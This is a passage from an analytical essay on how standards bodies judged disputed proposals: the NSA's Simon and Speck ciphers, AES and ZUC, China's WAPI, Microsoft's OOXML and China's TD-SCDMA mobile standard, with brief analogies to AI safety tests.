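A cipher of this kind repeats a simple scrambling step, a *round*, many times. Cryptanalysts attack shortened versions first, and the *security margin* is the share of rounds they cannot break. The NSA claimed margins averaging about 30 per cent and never below 25. Delegates recalculated them from the NSA's own document. The largest version of Simon with a 128-bit key has 68 rounds. The NSA estimated that the basic statistical weakness extends through 37 rounds, and said that a further effect might extend it by 50 per cent in the worst case, to about 55. An attacker can usually add a round at each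 end, which brings the total to about 57 and leaves a margin of roughly 15 per cent. By this method, all versions of Simon but one had margins between 12.5 and 27.8 per cent, and no version of Speck had a margin above 18.2 per cent.

The NSA replied that 50 per cent had been a very conservative upper bound and changed it to 25, which would bring the largest Simon back to about 29 per cent, close to the original claim. But the agency did not show how it had arrived at either the 50 or the 25. Its designers had also conceded in private correspondence that a weakness probably existed at 18 rounds, exactly 50 per cent more than the 12 rounds they had given for the smallest Simon. When delegates queried the calculation, the editors said that "any native English speaker" would understand the text, and declined to explain further to delegates who were not native speakers.

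The editors also refused to say whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics published later, or whether it knew of others. An intelligence agency had reason not to answer, since admitting that it knew of other attacks would have ended the ciphers' chances and denying it would have revealed the limits of its knowledge. But the silence left delegates with only the agency's record to judge by. According to delegates' recollections, a US expert who had also worked on Dual EC called that affair the elephant in the room and said the agency had apologised and it was time to move on.

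Ashur and Luykx (2018) compare the NSA's two ciphers to Dual EC DRBG in their title, *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*. Tomer Ashur, a Belgian delegate, was blunter in a remark that East Carolina University reproduces: "If you can't motivate your decisions, we can't trust you." He added that the Russians and Chinese were much more cooperative in addressing concerns. Neal Ziring of the NSA answered that NSA analysts had studied the ciphers for several years, that academics worldwide had done so since 2014, and that both were "good block ciphers with solid security".

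Approval required two-thirds of the countries voting for or against. The first ballot fell just short, at 15 to 8 with 26 abstentions. The second passed, at 15 to 7, but the group judged that serious opposition remained and sent the text out again. The third fell short, at 14 to 8. By then the editors had dropped all the versions with small blocks, which were the most efficient and the main reason to want the ciphers. In Wuhan in April 2018, the 16 countries present voted 8 to 4 to cancel the project, with 4 abstaining. The subcommittee later confirmed the decision, explaining that the ciphers lacked the necessary level of confidence and that this was "not a statement about the security or the quality of the algorithms".

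Only one subcommittee rejected Simon and Speck. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* records that ISO published standards in November 2018 for using the ciphers in radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, the small chips that track goods. A different subcommittee, SC 31, handles those standards, and its experts specialise in automatic identification, not cryptography. The NSA therefore obtained recognition for a narrower use from people less equipped to question the ciphers. The ISO/IEC record shows that the Simon standard permits a range of block and key lengths and that SC 31 confirmed it in April 2024. Outside ISO, Google added Speck to the Linux kernel in 2018 for use on cheap Android phones, but it abandoned the plan that year after other developers objected, and the kernel's maintainers removed the code.

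### AES and ZUC: public attack before approval

NIST had already taken a different approach in 1997, when it invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to propose a replacement for the ageing US encryption standard. Entrants had to publish their designs and explain their reasoning, analyse known attacks, and agree to let anyone use their design royalty-free if it won. NIST received 21 submissions and accepted 15 as complete in August 1998.

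The entrants and other cryptographers then tried to break them. At the first conference, that same month, several of them broke Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, soon after its designers presented it. Researchers found weaknesses in several others. In 1999 NIST cut the field to five: MARS from IBM, RC6 from RSA, Twofish from a mostly American team, Serpent from a team of British, Israeli and Danish researchers, and Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The NSA also reviewed the finalists, but it was one adviser among many and had no entry. At the last conference NIST asked participants for their views, and Rijndael received 86 favourable votes and MARS received 13.

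NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000 and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. An American agency had passed over three largely American finalists for a foreign design, which made it hard to argue that the contest served American firms or spies. ISO and IEC adopted AES in 2005, and the Wi-Fi security that competed with WAPI uses AES. In 2003 the US government also approved AES for its own classified information, so any hidden flaw would have put its own secrets at risk.

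China took a similar route with ZUC, a cipher that the Chinese Academy of Sciences designed for fourth-generation mobile networks. 3GPP, the mobile-standards partnership, had its own experts and outside academics examine the design before opening it to public review in 2010. Public reviewers found faults that the earlier reviewers had missed.

ZUC generates a stream of bits, the *keystream*, from a secret key and a public starting value that changes with every message. Two messages must never use the same keystream, because an eavesdropper could combine the encrypted messages and cancel it out. In December 2010 Hongjun Wu and colleagues in Singapore showed that in version 1.4 two different starting values could produce the same keystream. For about one key in 40,000, an attacker would find such a collision after trying about 10,000 pairs of starting values. Researchers at France's cybersecurity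 agency separately found a way to forge messages under the companion algorithm that detects tampering. In January 2011 the designers changed both algorithms, using the Singapore team's suggestion for the first fault, and opened them to another round of review. 3GPP approved them that September.

ZUC had advantages besides disclosure. 3GPP made it optional, which placed almost no burden on foreign operators, and 3GPP's members had a commercial reason to agree because the Chinese government wanted a domestic cipher in Chinese networks. WAPI in 2003 was compulsory as well as secret, so comparing the two cannot show how much of the difference came from disclosure. The ZUC case does show that foreign researchers, including a government agency, would work to repair a Chinese cipher when they could see it and its designers would change it.

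### Judging the sponsor

In each disputed case, the reviewers lacked something that only the sponsor had: the SMS4 algorithm, the origin of *Q*, or the NSA's own analysis of Simon and Speck. Since they could not inspect it, they had to decide whether to trust the sponsor. Reviewers of an AI safety test with hidden questions would similarly have to decide whether to trust the testers.

A sponsor's reputation can also help a design. SHA-256, a widely used function that computes a short fingerprint of a file, came from the NSA without a published rationale, and the world adopted it. China's 2008 WAPI draft specifies it. Dual EC benefited from the same trust. The subcommittee SC 27 accepted it in 2005 even though it was slow and biased. In 2018 SC 27 rejected Simon and Speck, although nobody had broken the full version of either. On technical merit alone, the subcommittee should have made the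 opposite choices. The best explanation is what its members had learned about the NSA in between.

Disclosure was not enough to get Simon and Speck accepted. The NSA published the complete ciphers nearly five years before the final vote, and academics attacked them freely. One possible explanation is that publishing an algorithm only removes doubts that outsiders can settle by attacking it. The NSA employs many cryptanalysts, and delegates feared it might know an attack that academics had not found. Only an explanation of the agency's design choices could have eased that fear, and the AES competition had required entrants to explain theirs.

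The votes on the NSA's ciphers were close. If one country had switched in the third ballot, the result would have been 15 to 7, which met the threshold in 2017. Several of the countries that voted no had cited the missing rationale as a reason. It is at least plausible that one of them would have switched if the NSA had fully explained how the designers chose the number of rounds and provided tools to reproduce the choice. A neutral editor might also have helped. Some delegates probably felt that no answer from the NSA would have been enough after 2013, and Norway and Germany objected from the start.

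Suspicion of the sponsor can also be mistaken. In the 1970s the NSA helped IBM with the Data Encryption Standard, the cipher that AES replaced, and the two kept the reasons for its internal tables secret. Critics suspected a back door for years. Around 1990 academics discovered a powerful new attack, and it emerged that the designers had known of it and had chosen the tables to resist it. Critics were right, though, that the shorter key the NSA had pressed for made the cipher easier to break. They could check the key for themselves, but not the tables.

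## International ballots: the votes on WAPI and on Microsoft's document format

China applied to ISO and IEC for approval of WAPI in July 2004, three months after it agreed with the United States to suspend the compulsory rule. Approval would have helped Chinese negotiators considerably, because under WTO law foreigners would have found it much harder to attack WAPI as a trade barrier if it were an ISO standard. China chose the fast track. Microsoft's document format took the same route nine months after the WAPI ballot closed, and the argument was just as bitter, though the result was different.

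### How the fast track works

Alan Bryden and Aharon Amit, the heads of ISO and IEC, described the procedure in a 2008 memo, which Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces. It had six steps:

1. A participating national body, or an outside organisation with special liaison status, submits a finished standard.
2. National bodies have 30 days to point out contradictions with existing ISO, IEC or JTC 1 standards. Officials then have up to three months to try to resolve them, and may call a meeting.
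3. All national bodies of ISO and IEC, including those outside JTC 1, have five months to vote and can attach comments.
4. A ballot resolution meeting goes through the comments and agrees changes to the text.
5. National bodies have 30 days to change their votes. If the draft still falls short, the fast track ends, though the sponsor can start again under the ordinary procedure.
6. Participating members have two months to appeal.

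A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by JTC 1's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions count towards neither figure. Because the two conditions apply to different groups of voters, supporters and opponents can cite different but accurate percentages from the same ballot.

The check for contradictions covers only standards inside the ISO and IEC system. In a set of slides, the IETF (2013), the body behind the internet's basic protocols, complained that governments could fast-track a national standard without anyone checking whether it conflicted with work done outside that system. According to the same slides, the World Wide Web Consortium obtained ISO numbers for some of its specifications partly to discourage rival national standards.

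### Two drafts for one standard

ISO and IEC already had a Wi-Fi standard, 8802-11, which followed the IEEE's 802.11. When the IEEE amended 802.11, the national bodies normally approved the amendment without argument. A member of the IEEE working group told IT World Canada that nobody had ever brought in an 802.11 proposal from outside the group.

WAPI's first submission never reached a ballot. JTC 1 circulated it in 2004, voided it, and a few days later circulated the IEEE's 802.11i. In a letter filed with the IEEE 802.11 Working Group (2004), the Chinese committee protested that it had followed the rules and asked why JTC 1 had voided the submission. SC 6, the JTC 1 subcommittee for networks, took up both proposals in Orlando that November, but according to Gao the United States refused visas to three of China's five experts. At a special meeting in Frankfurt in February 2005, the organisers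 took WAPI off the agenda on procedural grounds and the Chinese delegation walked out. Sources told InformationWeek that a revised submission had replaced the original and lost its place on the fast track, and that the two sides disagreed about who could withdraw a proposal and when.

ISO then agreed to evaluate WAPI alongside 802.11i. In August 2005 IEEE and Chinese engineers met in Beijing to try to merge the two designs, but failed. The national bodies voted on both between 7 October 2005 and 7 March 2006.

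WAPI and 802.11i were on separate ballots, so a country could vote for both drafts or for neither. But both drafts amended the same part of the same standard. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *Fast Track Executive Summary Letter* (2006) warned that nobody could combine them into one text without contradicting the requirements of each. In earlier comments on WAPI, the group had said that approving it would block all future IEEE contributions to the ISO standard, whereas approving 802.11i would leave several ways to bring WAPI in later. This was an engineering forecast, but it could also sound like a threat because the IEEE supplied the standard.

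### The ballots of March 2006

The results for both drafts leaked within days. InformationWeek, citing documents seen by the trade paper EE Times, reported 22 per cent support for WAPI and 86 per cent for 802.11i. According to Gao, 8 of 30 countries (27 per cent) voted for WAPI and 24 of 31 (77 per cent) for 802.11i. The Chinese promoters quote the same counts of 8 and 24 in CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006).

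Abstentions could explain the difference on 802.11i, since 24 of 28 is 86 per cent, but not the one on WAPI, because leaving abstainers out of the 30 would raise its share above 27 per cent. The lower figure must come from a smaller group of voters in which WAPI had fewer than eight supporters. That group was probably JTC 1's participating members, whose votes decide the first condition; five out of 23, for example, would give 22 per cent. InformationWeek wrongly described its percentages as shares of "ISO's members", most of whom did not vote. The Associated Press reported 25 countries for the IEEE's version, one more than the other accounts, and the record contains no explanation for the extra vote.

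None of this affects the result, because WAPI needed two-thirds of the participating members and had about a quarter of the votes by any count. The two totals, 24 and 8, add up to more than the 31 countries that voted on 802.11i, so at least one country probably voted for both drafts.

In the comments attached to their votes, some national bodies objected that China had developed WAPI in a relatively closed way and had not disclosed the security algorithms, and that WAPI was incompatible with 802.11i and earlier Wi-Fi. Gao adds that these bodies could not rule out a back door. The complaint about secrecy was partly out of date, because China had published the cipher two months before voting closed. New Zealand's body, more favourably, thought elements of WAPI were "potentially valuable additions" to the standard and did not see approval of 802.11i as the last step. Many other bodies wanted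 the two designs harmonised, with 802.11i as the base.

It is hard to tell how far these reasons were the voters' own. In minutes from January 2006, the IEEE 802.11 Working Group (2006) listed documents to send to the national bodies, including a summary of its objections "in ISO comments format". The working group's template has "XX" where a voter would put its country code. One ready-made comment was that the fast track was for mature standards and that WAPI could not be one, because the IEEE's own list of objections ran to over 50 pages. A national body that pasted in such a comment may still have agreed with it, and small bodies with few wireless experts had good reason to borrow experts' analysis. But identical objections from several countries are weaker evidence than they look, since one person may have written them all.

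### China's appeals

The Chinese promoters immediately accused the IEEE of "dirty tricks", including deception and misinformation, in a statement quoted in *ISO Says “No” to WAPI, China is Not Amused*. They claimed that Intel dominated the IEEE and had used its influence over the media to slander WAPI. They also complained about two IEEE papers, one from September 2005 aimed at keeping WAPI off the fast track and one from November asking countries to vote against it.

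The Standardization Administration of China appealed to ISO in April and again in May 2006. InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat* reports that the Chinese side claimed to have 49 pieces of evidence. The charges included insults to China, intimidation and threats, but China's state news agency gave no details, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *China Accuses US Group of Conspiracy in Wireless Standards Battle* (2006).

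The IEEE denied any impropriety and said that China was not following the rules. When the ballot resolution meeting opened in Prague in June, the Chinese delegation walked out, calling the atmosphere "extremely unfair". Steve Mills, who chaired the IEEE's standards board, replied that China had "lost another valuable opportunity" to discuss the technical merits. His statement, quoted in *China Walks Out of Encryption Meeting* (Hawke, 2006), also renewed the offer to harmonise the designs. The Chinese promoters had already dismissed that offer as hypocritical, because it meant approving 802.11i first and then using Chinese technology to repair it.

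The IEEE lobbied hard enough that some voters remarked on it. The fast-track rules did not forbid lobbying, and China's national body also wrote to ISO members in February 2006, while voting was open. China could also vote on its own proposal, while the IEEE had no vote. China had stronger grievances about what happened before the ballot. Its experts missed the Orlando meeting because the host country kept them out, and JTC 1 cancelled China's first submission before explaining why. Neither event can have changed many votes in 2006, but together they gave Chinese officials reason to distrust the process before it began.

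ISO dismissed the appeals. It published 802.11i in December 2006 and deleted the WAPI project in April 2007.

### The second attempt, 2008 to 2011

By 2008 China had stopped asking ISO to replace Wi-Fi's security and instead wanted WAPI recognised as a stand-alone standard that manufacturers could use as an alternative. The IEEE preferred that SC 6 publish WAPI as a technical report, which informs readers but sets no requirements. China had listed a technical report as acceptable but rejected the IEEE's version because of the conditions attached. The China National Body's *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008) answers the IEEE's case against a separate standard point by point.

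One IEEE argument, based on "organizational memory", was that only its engineers could safely revise 802.11, because they had written it and knew the reason for each part. The Chinese body replied that the countries in SC 6 had millions of experts, that one 802.11 amendment had begun in Europe, and that an open organisation's memory should be in its published documents. This reply answers the claim of exclusive authority well, but it deals less well with the practical problem that whoever changes one part of a standard has to keep up with the people changing the rest.

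The IEEE also predicted that WAPI would become an "orphan" as 802.11 developed without it. IEEE 802 (2009), the committee above the working group, later wrote that a separate WAPI would cut its users off from most amendments since 2003, including those for faster transmission and quicker roaming between access points. China expected the two organisations to stay coordinated by keeping each other informed.

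The broadest disagreement was over whether there should be one standard or several. The IEEE said that a second security system broke the principle of one standard, and China answered, correctly, that ISO and IEC often published alternatives. China's paper ended less persuasively, warning that further obstacles would "hurt again the feeling of China".

In October 2009 China proposed a new project for WAPI under the ordinary procedure. It cited research on attacks to show that Wi-Fi was insecure. IEEE 802 checked the citations and found that they concerned networks that used no security, WEP, or WEP's stopgap successor, which the industry was already phasing out. No one had published an attack on the security that the current standard required. Five countries (China, South Korea, the Czech Republic, Switzerland and Kenya) nevertheless supported the project, while the United States and Britain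 opposed it.

Detailed talks began only in June 2011, without the Czechs or the Kenyans, and soon stalled. China still justified WAPI by the weakness of WEP, which the IEEE had abandoned years before. In October 2011 China withdrew the proposal for reasons that remain unclear, and SC 6 cancelled the project.

The dispute continued after WAPI. From about 2012 the IEEE submitted many of its network standards to ISO and IEC, and China's standards body regularly objected to their security. In *Invitation to attend IEEE 802 March 2017 Plenary Session*, Nikolich (2017) invited Chinese experts to present their concerns in Vancouver and admitted that years of assertion and denial had frustrated both sides. IEEE 802 (2017) called the dispute a "long-lasting impasse" and noted that no other country in SC 6 had filed such comments on the most disputed standard. Five years later, the IEEE was still answering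 the Chinese body's comments on Wi-Fi (Stanley, *IEEE 802/802.11 Working Group Response*, 2022).

### Microsoft's document format

Office Open XML (OOXML) is the file format of Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It was a company's standard with no government sponsor, and Microsoft already dominated the market. But ISO had approved a rival, the Open Document Format (ODF), in 2006, and governments had begun to care whether their files followed an international standard.

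Microsoft took the format to Ecma International, an industry association with the right to use the fast track. Ecma's committee included Apple, Intel, Novell and the British Library. Ecma submitted the committee's version to JTC 1 in December 2006, and twenty countries replied in the 30-day review. After Ecma answered them, officials decided that only a vote could settle the matter and started the ballot without calling a meeting.

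Voting closed on 2 September 2007. Of the 87 countries that took part, 51 voted yes, 18 voted no and 18 abstained. The draft missed both conditions:

- Among participating members it had 17 votes out of 32, or 53 per cent. It needed 22.
- Among all voters, 18 of 69 were against, or 26 per cent. One fewer would have been enough to meet this condition.

Two days later, Microsoft's *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007) correctly announced that 74 per cent of qualified votes (51 of 69) were in favour. But that figure did not show the result among participating members, where the draft was furthest from passing. Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007) reproduces ISO's announcement, which gave the figures on which the draft failed.

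The voting had already caused trouble inside some national bodies. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee offered business partners "marketing contributions" if they joined the national committee and voted yes. Microsoft said the employee had violated company policy and had retracted the offer. The Swedish body annulled its vote because one company had voted more than once, and later required members to take part in the work before voting. A company with subsidiaries and partners in many countries can try to influence many national votes.

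The national bodies had sent in 3,500 comments. Merging duplicates left 1,027 issues, which the ballot resolution meeting in Geneva had five days to address in February 2008. Delegates discussed only 67 of Ecma's responses, according to South Africa's appeal. They settled the rest by marking their votes on a form, a method the meeting had approved by 29 votes to none with two abstentions.

Enough countries then changed their votes for Microsoft's format to pass. ISO (2008) announced that 75 per cent of participating members were now in favour and 14 per cent of all voters were against.

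Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval of Microsoft's format. South Africa's body argued that voting on undiscussed changes had forced countries to "write a blank cheque" to the draft's authors. It also objected that large multinationals could influence many national bodies and so overrule the legitimate concerns of others. Venezuela complained that countries had to analyse too much in too little time. Several of the four protested that they had not been shown the final text before voting.

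Bryden and Amit recommended rejecting all four appeals. They noted that Brazil, as an observer, had no right to appeal, and that the rules did not require a final text at that stage. They said it was up to national bodies to judge whether time had been too short, and that those bodies had done so by voting. In August the two management boards dropped the appeals, none of which had won the required two-thirds support, according to the ISO release in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008).

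Government software officials from Brazil, South Africa, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba and Paraguay responded to the dismissal in early September by jointly declaring that they would no longer assume an ISO standard was valid for government use. Mail & Guardian's *SA joins ISO dissent over Microsoft decision* (2008) reported that the six countries were questioning ISO's relevance. ISO and IEC published OOXML in November.

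### When the losers reject the result

Countries that vote for a standard already believe it deserves approval, so a ballot adds legitimacy mainly by giving the losing side a reason to accept the standard. The losers will accept it only if they think the vote was fair. Both fast-track ballots produced clear majorities but failed to persuade the main losers. China said in its 2008 paper that it would not adopt 802.11i in its national standard, even though ISO had approved it.

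The losing side also has an obvious motive to call a vote unfair, so it helps to check whether anyone without the same stake made the same complaints. On WAPI, other countries mentioned the IEEE's lobbying, but only China appealed. On OOXML, four countries raised overlapping complaints about the same five-day meeting, and one of them, Venezuela, had voted yes in 2007. The case that the procedure was poor is therefore stronger for OOXML, although officials followed the rules in both votes.

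Bryden and Amit's response to the complaint about the shortage of time was also circular. The appellants objected to the conditions in which countries had voted, and the memo cited the votes as proof that those conditions were adequate. In 2017, SC 27 could send the NSA's ciphers out for another ballot even though the vote had passed, but the fast track had no equivalent safeguard. A meeting to resolve comments can persuade some opponents, but once the vote meets the thresholds, the remaining objections have no further effect.

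OOXML and 802.11i could spread without the consent of the countries that lost the votes, because Office and Wi-Fi already had hundreds of millions of users. A standard that depends on governments choosing to follow it, as an AI safety test probably would, lacks that advantage.

### Market power and the voters' reasons

China attributed its defeat to incumbents protecting their market. The IEEE gave this some support when it wrote to voters that buyers were installing more than 275,000 Wi-Fi devices a day, up from about 50,000 in 2004. A large installed base is a reason to choose a standard regardless of how secure it is, and it also made the incompatibility that voters complained of expensive. The two explanations therefore overlap, because voters who objected to incompatibility were partly describing the incumbents' market power in engineering terms.

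The effect of the undisclosed cipher is easier to isolate. Secrecy damaged WAPI in 2006, but China published the cipher years before the second attempt, and cryptographers had found no practical attack on it. WAPI still failed because it duplicated existing standards and its backers lacked evidence that Wi-Fi needed replacing. By then 802.11i had repaired the fault that WAPI was meant to fix, and over a billion devices used the IEEE's standards.

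Microsoft dominated office software in 2007, but its market power was not enough to win that year's vote, in which only 17 of the 32 participating members that voted yes or no supported its format. Market power may have helped it in 2008, though the vote totals don't show whether the revised text persuaded national committees or whether they were pressured. Countries also applied the argument against duplicate standards inconsistently. The United States supported a second document format in 2007 but opposed WAPI, while China did the reverse.

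## Official recognition without foreign users: TD-SCDMA

In 2000, six years before ISO and IEC rejected WAPI, the ITU approved China's TD-SCDMA (Time Division–Synchronous Code Division Multiple Access), one of several designs for 3G mobile networks, which promised faster data as well as calls. China then took almost nine years to bring the standard to market, and operators in other countries hardly used it.

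### Taking turns on one frequency

In all three main 3G standards, many phones can transmit on the same frequency at once, because each phone marks its signal with a code that lets the receiver pick it out. The standards differ in how they separate the two directions of a call. WCDMA, which European and Japanese firms backed, and CDMA2000, which Qualcomm developed, use one channel for sending and another for receiving. In TD-SCDMA, the phone and the base station take turns on a single channel, in time slots shorter than a thousandth of a second.

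With a single channel, a regulator does not have to find two matching blocks of radio spectrum. An operator can also give most of the slots to downloads when customers receive more than they send. However, the system depends on precise timing. A base station that transmits while its neighbour is receiving can drown out signals from the neighbour's phones. The system also needs short pauses to let signals in the air arrive, and these limit how far a phone can be from the station. The "synchronous" in the name refers to a Chinese technique for keeping the signals of all phones aligned in time when they reach the station.

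Yan and Li (2018), in *Balancing Between 'De Facto' and 'De Jure' in Standard-setting Strategy*, say that TD-SCDMA had several times the capacity of its rivals because its channel was only 1.6 megahertz (MHz) wide. Channel width alone does not prove this, since a narrow channel also carries less traffic than a wide one. They have better grounds for saying that the design suited crowded cities and could connect to the central equipment of existing GSM networks, the second-generation system used in most of the world.

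### How it won approval

The Chinese half of the technology came from a joint venture that a state research academy set up in 1995 with Cwill, a company founded by two Chinese engineers working in the United States. When the ITU invited proposals for 3G in April 1997, China at first registered only a team to evaluate other countries' entries. In 1998 two ministries chose TD-SCDMA as the Chinese entry, and the academy submitted it at the deadline at the end of June. The ITU received 16 proposals, and the other 15 came from developed countries.

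The other half came from the German company Siemens. *Chinese Experience with Global 3G Standard-Setting* (Whalley, Zhou and An, 2009) reports that Siemens moved its support to the Chinese proposal after Europe dropped a time-division design Siemens favoured in order to unite behind WCDMA. It puts Siemens's spending on TD-SCDMA between 1998 and 2003 at $70 million, a figure a Siemens manager gave at a press conference. *Chinese institutions and standardization* (Kshetri, Palvia and Dai, 2011) gives $1 billion by early 2001, which is hard to reconcile with the $70 million figure.

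The ITU had hoped to merge the proposals into one or two standards, but in May 2000 it approved five radio technologies, including TD-SCDMA. 3GPP, which writes the detailed specifications, accepted TD-SCDMA in March 2001.

Siemens's backing and the size of the Chinese market helped TD-SCDMA win ITU approval. Yan and Li report that the European, Japanese and American camps all courted the Chinese delegates, and that WCDMA's and CDMA2000's supporters were too busy fighting each other to resist a third entrant. Approval also required very little of the other members. WAPI would have changed the same part of the Wi-Fi standard as the IEEE's own amendment, whereas the ITU could add TD-SCDMA to a list without removing anything or obliging any operator to buy it. The listing gave operators little guidance on which technology to choose. According to the ITU's *Third-Generation (3G) Mobile* (2003),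 regulators, operators and manufacturers had by then given most of their support to WCDMA and CDMA2000.

### Nine years of preparation

South Korea had a CDMA2000 network in October 2000, and Japan had a WCDMA network a year later. In China, few companies wanted to work on TD-SCDMA apart from Datang, the state-linked firm in charge of it. Even Huawei and ZTE, the leading Chinese equipment makers, were investing in the two rival standards.

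The government tried to change their minds with spectrum and money. In October 2002 it reserved 155 MHz for TD-SCDMA and 60 MHz for each rival standard, and a week later eight Chinese manufacturers formed an industry alliance. In 2004, the year it promised the United States it would stay neutral between 3G technologies, it put 768 million yuan into the alliance's research. In 2007 a state bank lent Datang's mobile subsidiary 4.6 billion yuan for 15 years without interest.

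Foreign companies hedged by forming partnerships with Chinese firms. Siemens fell out with Datang in 2003 over which version of the standard to develop and formed a joint venture with Huawei instead. Nokia, Ericsson and Alcatel also found Chinese partners. These partnerships were a cheap way to stay in the Chinese market, and no foreign supplier had to stop selling anything, which helps to explain why no coalition formed against TD-SCDMA as one had against WAPI.

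Chips were the weakest point, and they made handsets perform poorly in laboratory tests in 2005. The ministry nevertheless declared TD-SCDMA the national standard in January 2006 and paid for trials in five cities. Commit, a chip company whose 17 founders included Nokia and Texas Instruments, went bankrupt in 2008. China Mobile opened a trial service in eight cities in April 2008, in time for the Beijing Olympics. *After China's golden Olympics, 3G looms large*, a commentary from that year, reported that China Mobile's managers were discreetly complaining about equipment failures, and called the government's long wait for the technology a "foolish bet".

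In January 2009 the ministry issued three licences, giving TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, WCDMA to China Unicom and CDMA2000 to China Telecom. China Mobile was the richest operator and could best afford to support an immature technology. It also had over three-quarters of the country's mobile customers, and GSMA Intelligence described reducing that dominance as a key consideration in the licensing.

### What China Mobile got for 200 billion yuan

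Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) cites a Nomura Securities forecast that network spending would exceed 188 billion yuan by the end of that year. Marketing and support for compatible devices brought the estimated total to 200 billion yuan, about $32 billion.

Handsets were scarce from the start. Kshetri and colleagues count about 100 TD-SCDMA models in May 2008, compared with more than 650 for WCDMA and 950 for CDMA2000. Of the first 60,000 phones that China Mobile bought for its trials, the Korean firms Samsung and LG supplied 9,000 and Chinese firms supplied the rest. China Daily (2009) reported that the big multinationals were waiting to see what happened because no operator abroad had deployed the standard commercially.

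China Mobile tried to make up for this with subsidies. Fierce Network's *China Mobile's lowers its TD-SCDMA sights* reported that the company had set aside 10 billion yuan for devices in 2009 and aimed for three million users, which comes to more than 3,300 yuan for each intended user. GSMA Intelligence's *China Mobile reports slowing revenue and profit growth in H1 2009* reported 959,000 users at the end of June, which was less than 1 per cent of China Mobile's customers.

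Subscriber numbers then grew quickly. In October 2011 China Mobile had 41 per cent of China's 110 million 3G subscribers, according to Ashai in *Maravedis*, which made it the largest 3G operator. In February 2013 the ministry counted 104 million TD-SCDMA subscribers, still about 40 per cent of the 3G total. This was a poor result for a company with most of the country's mobile customers. At the end of 2011, 3G accounted for 8 per cent of China Mobile's connections, compared with 20 per cent at Unicom and 26 per cent at China Telecom, according to GSMA Intelligence. The subscriber figures also overstate the standard's success. *China Mobile Pays a Price for Being First*, a press article from that winter, noted that many of these customers used the network through fixed-line handsets and bought no data.

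TD-SCDMA had almost no networks outside China. A $58 million trial network opened in South Korea in 2007. In September 2008 the industry alliance announced Europe's first commercial TD-SCDMA network, in Italy, but its builders had started work only that month, so it can hardly have been large. By comparison, WCDMA had 162 networks in 72 countries by June 2007. In 2014 China Mobile decided to stop expanding its 3G network and invest in 4G instead, and an industry insider quoted in Kinney's *RIP* called TD-SCDMA dead.

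### Why a newcomer has to pay its users

A phone network becomes more useful as more people join it, an effect that economists call a *network effect*. A small model with invented numbers shows what this does to a late entrant. Suppose that a standard's value to one user, in yuan over the life of a phone, is

value = quality + 0.5 × (users in millions).

The established standard's quality is worth 100 yuan to each user, and its network of 200 million users is worth another 100, for a total of 200 yuan. The newcomer's quality is slightly better, at 110 yuan, but it has no users to add to that value. If both cost the same, the first person to switch loses 90 yuan, so the sponsor must pay at least that much to attract anyone. Each million users who switch add half a yuan to the newcomer's value and take half a yuan from its rival's, which narrows the gap by one yuan.

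| Users who have switched (millions) | Newcomer's value | Established standard's value | Subsidy needed per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 200 | 90 |
| 30 | 125 | 185 | 60 |
| 60 | 140 | 170 | 30 |
| 90 | 155 | 155 | 0 |

The newcomer no longer needs subsidies after it reaches 90 million users. If the sponsor pays each person exactly what they would lose by switching at that point, the average payment is 45 yuan and the total is 90 million × 45, or about 4 billion yuan. A sponsor that runs out of money at 60 million users has wasted most of what it spent, because the next user would still lose 30 yuan by switching. If the newcomer's quality were 80 instead of 110, the first subsidy would be 120 yuan, and the sponsor would have to subsidize 120 million people for a total of 7.2 billion yuan.

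A dual-mode phone works on both networks, so its owner gets the new network's quality and keeps the benefit of the old network's 200 million existing users. That makes it worth 110 + 100 = 210 yuan. If the second radio adds 30 yuan to the price, the net value is 180 yuan and the subsidy falls from 90 yuan to 20. No subsidy is needed once the extra cost drops below 10 yuan. However, dual-mode owners still count as users of the old network, so that network never weakens, and only cheaper devices, not more users, can remove the remaining 20-yuan subsidy.

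The model leaves out expectations. People need no subsidy to switch if they are sure everyone else will, and a government can try to create that certainty. Declaring TD-SCDMA the national standard may have been such an attempt, but the government licensed all three standards in 2009, which assured Chinese buyers that they would not have to switch.

Unlike in the model, real operators connect their networks, so a TD-SCDMA subscriber could call anyone. The benefits of a large user base were a wide choice of phones, low equipment prices, good coverage and the ability to use a phone abroad. Chinese firms made phones that combined TD-SCDMA with GSM from early on, so in principle a customer outside 3G coverage could fall back on the old network. This eased the coverage problem but did not bring in the phones that people wanted. Unicom had the iPhone from 2009, and Apple had little reason to build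 a TD-SCDMA version for one operator in one country.

Foreign operators faced the same extra costs, but had no Chinese ministry to cover them. The ITU's members could approve the standard at no cost to themselves, but each operator that adopted it would have had to buy base stations from a few suppliers and offer customers a limited choice of phones. The ITU could not supply more phones, and adoption was up to the operators and their customers.

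### Whether it failed

Yan and Li call TD-SCDMA a success and WAPI a failure, judging them by international approval and an effective industry alliance. They credit the government with restraint because it never made TD-SCDMA compulsory for manufacturers. That is a fair contrast with the WAPI decree, although China Mobile had no choice about using TD-SCDMA in 2009. Neither criterion measures the number of users, and the approval was complete by 2001, before anyone had sold a TD-SCDMA phone.

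Just before the licences were issued, Whalley and colleagues judged that the negotiation had set a precedent for developing countries but that the standard was commercially unproven. They also counted learning as a benefit. Chinese representatives attended a European standards meeting for the first time in 1997, and within four years they had taken a proposal through the ITU and 3GPP. Learning is the most plausible of the claimed gains, and it can be tested against TD-LTE, the 4G standard that followed.

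The government might also have wanted to build up China's manufacturers. Domestic firms won an 88% share of one China Mobile 3G contract round worth more than 8.6 billion yuan (Shine, *Domestic firms acquire 88% share of China Mobile 3G bid*). That is weak evidence of competitiveness, because the buyer was a state company and foreign suppliers had invested little in the technology. If the goal was to reduce China Mobile's dominance, the policy worked, because the operator's share of 3G customers was far below its share of all customers. But the government could have done that without creating a standard.

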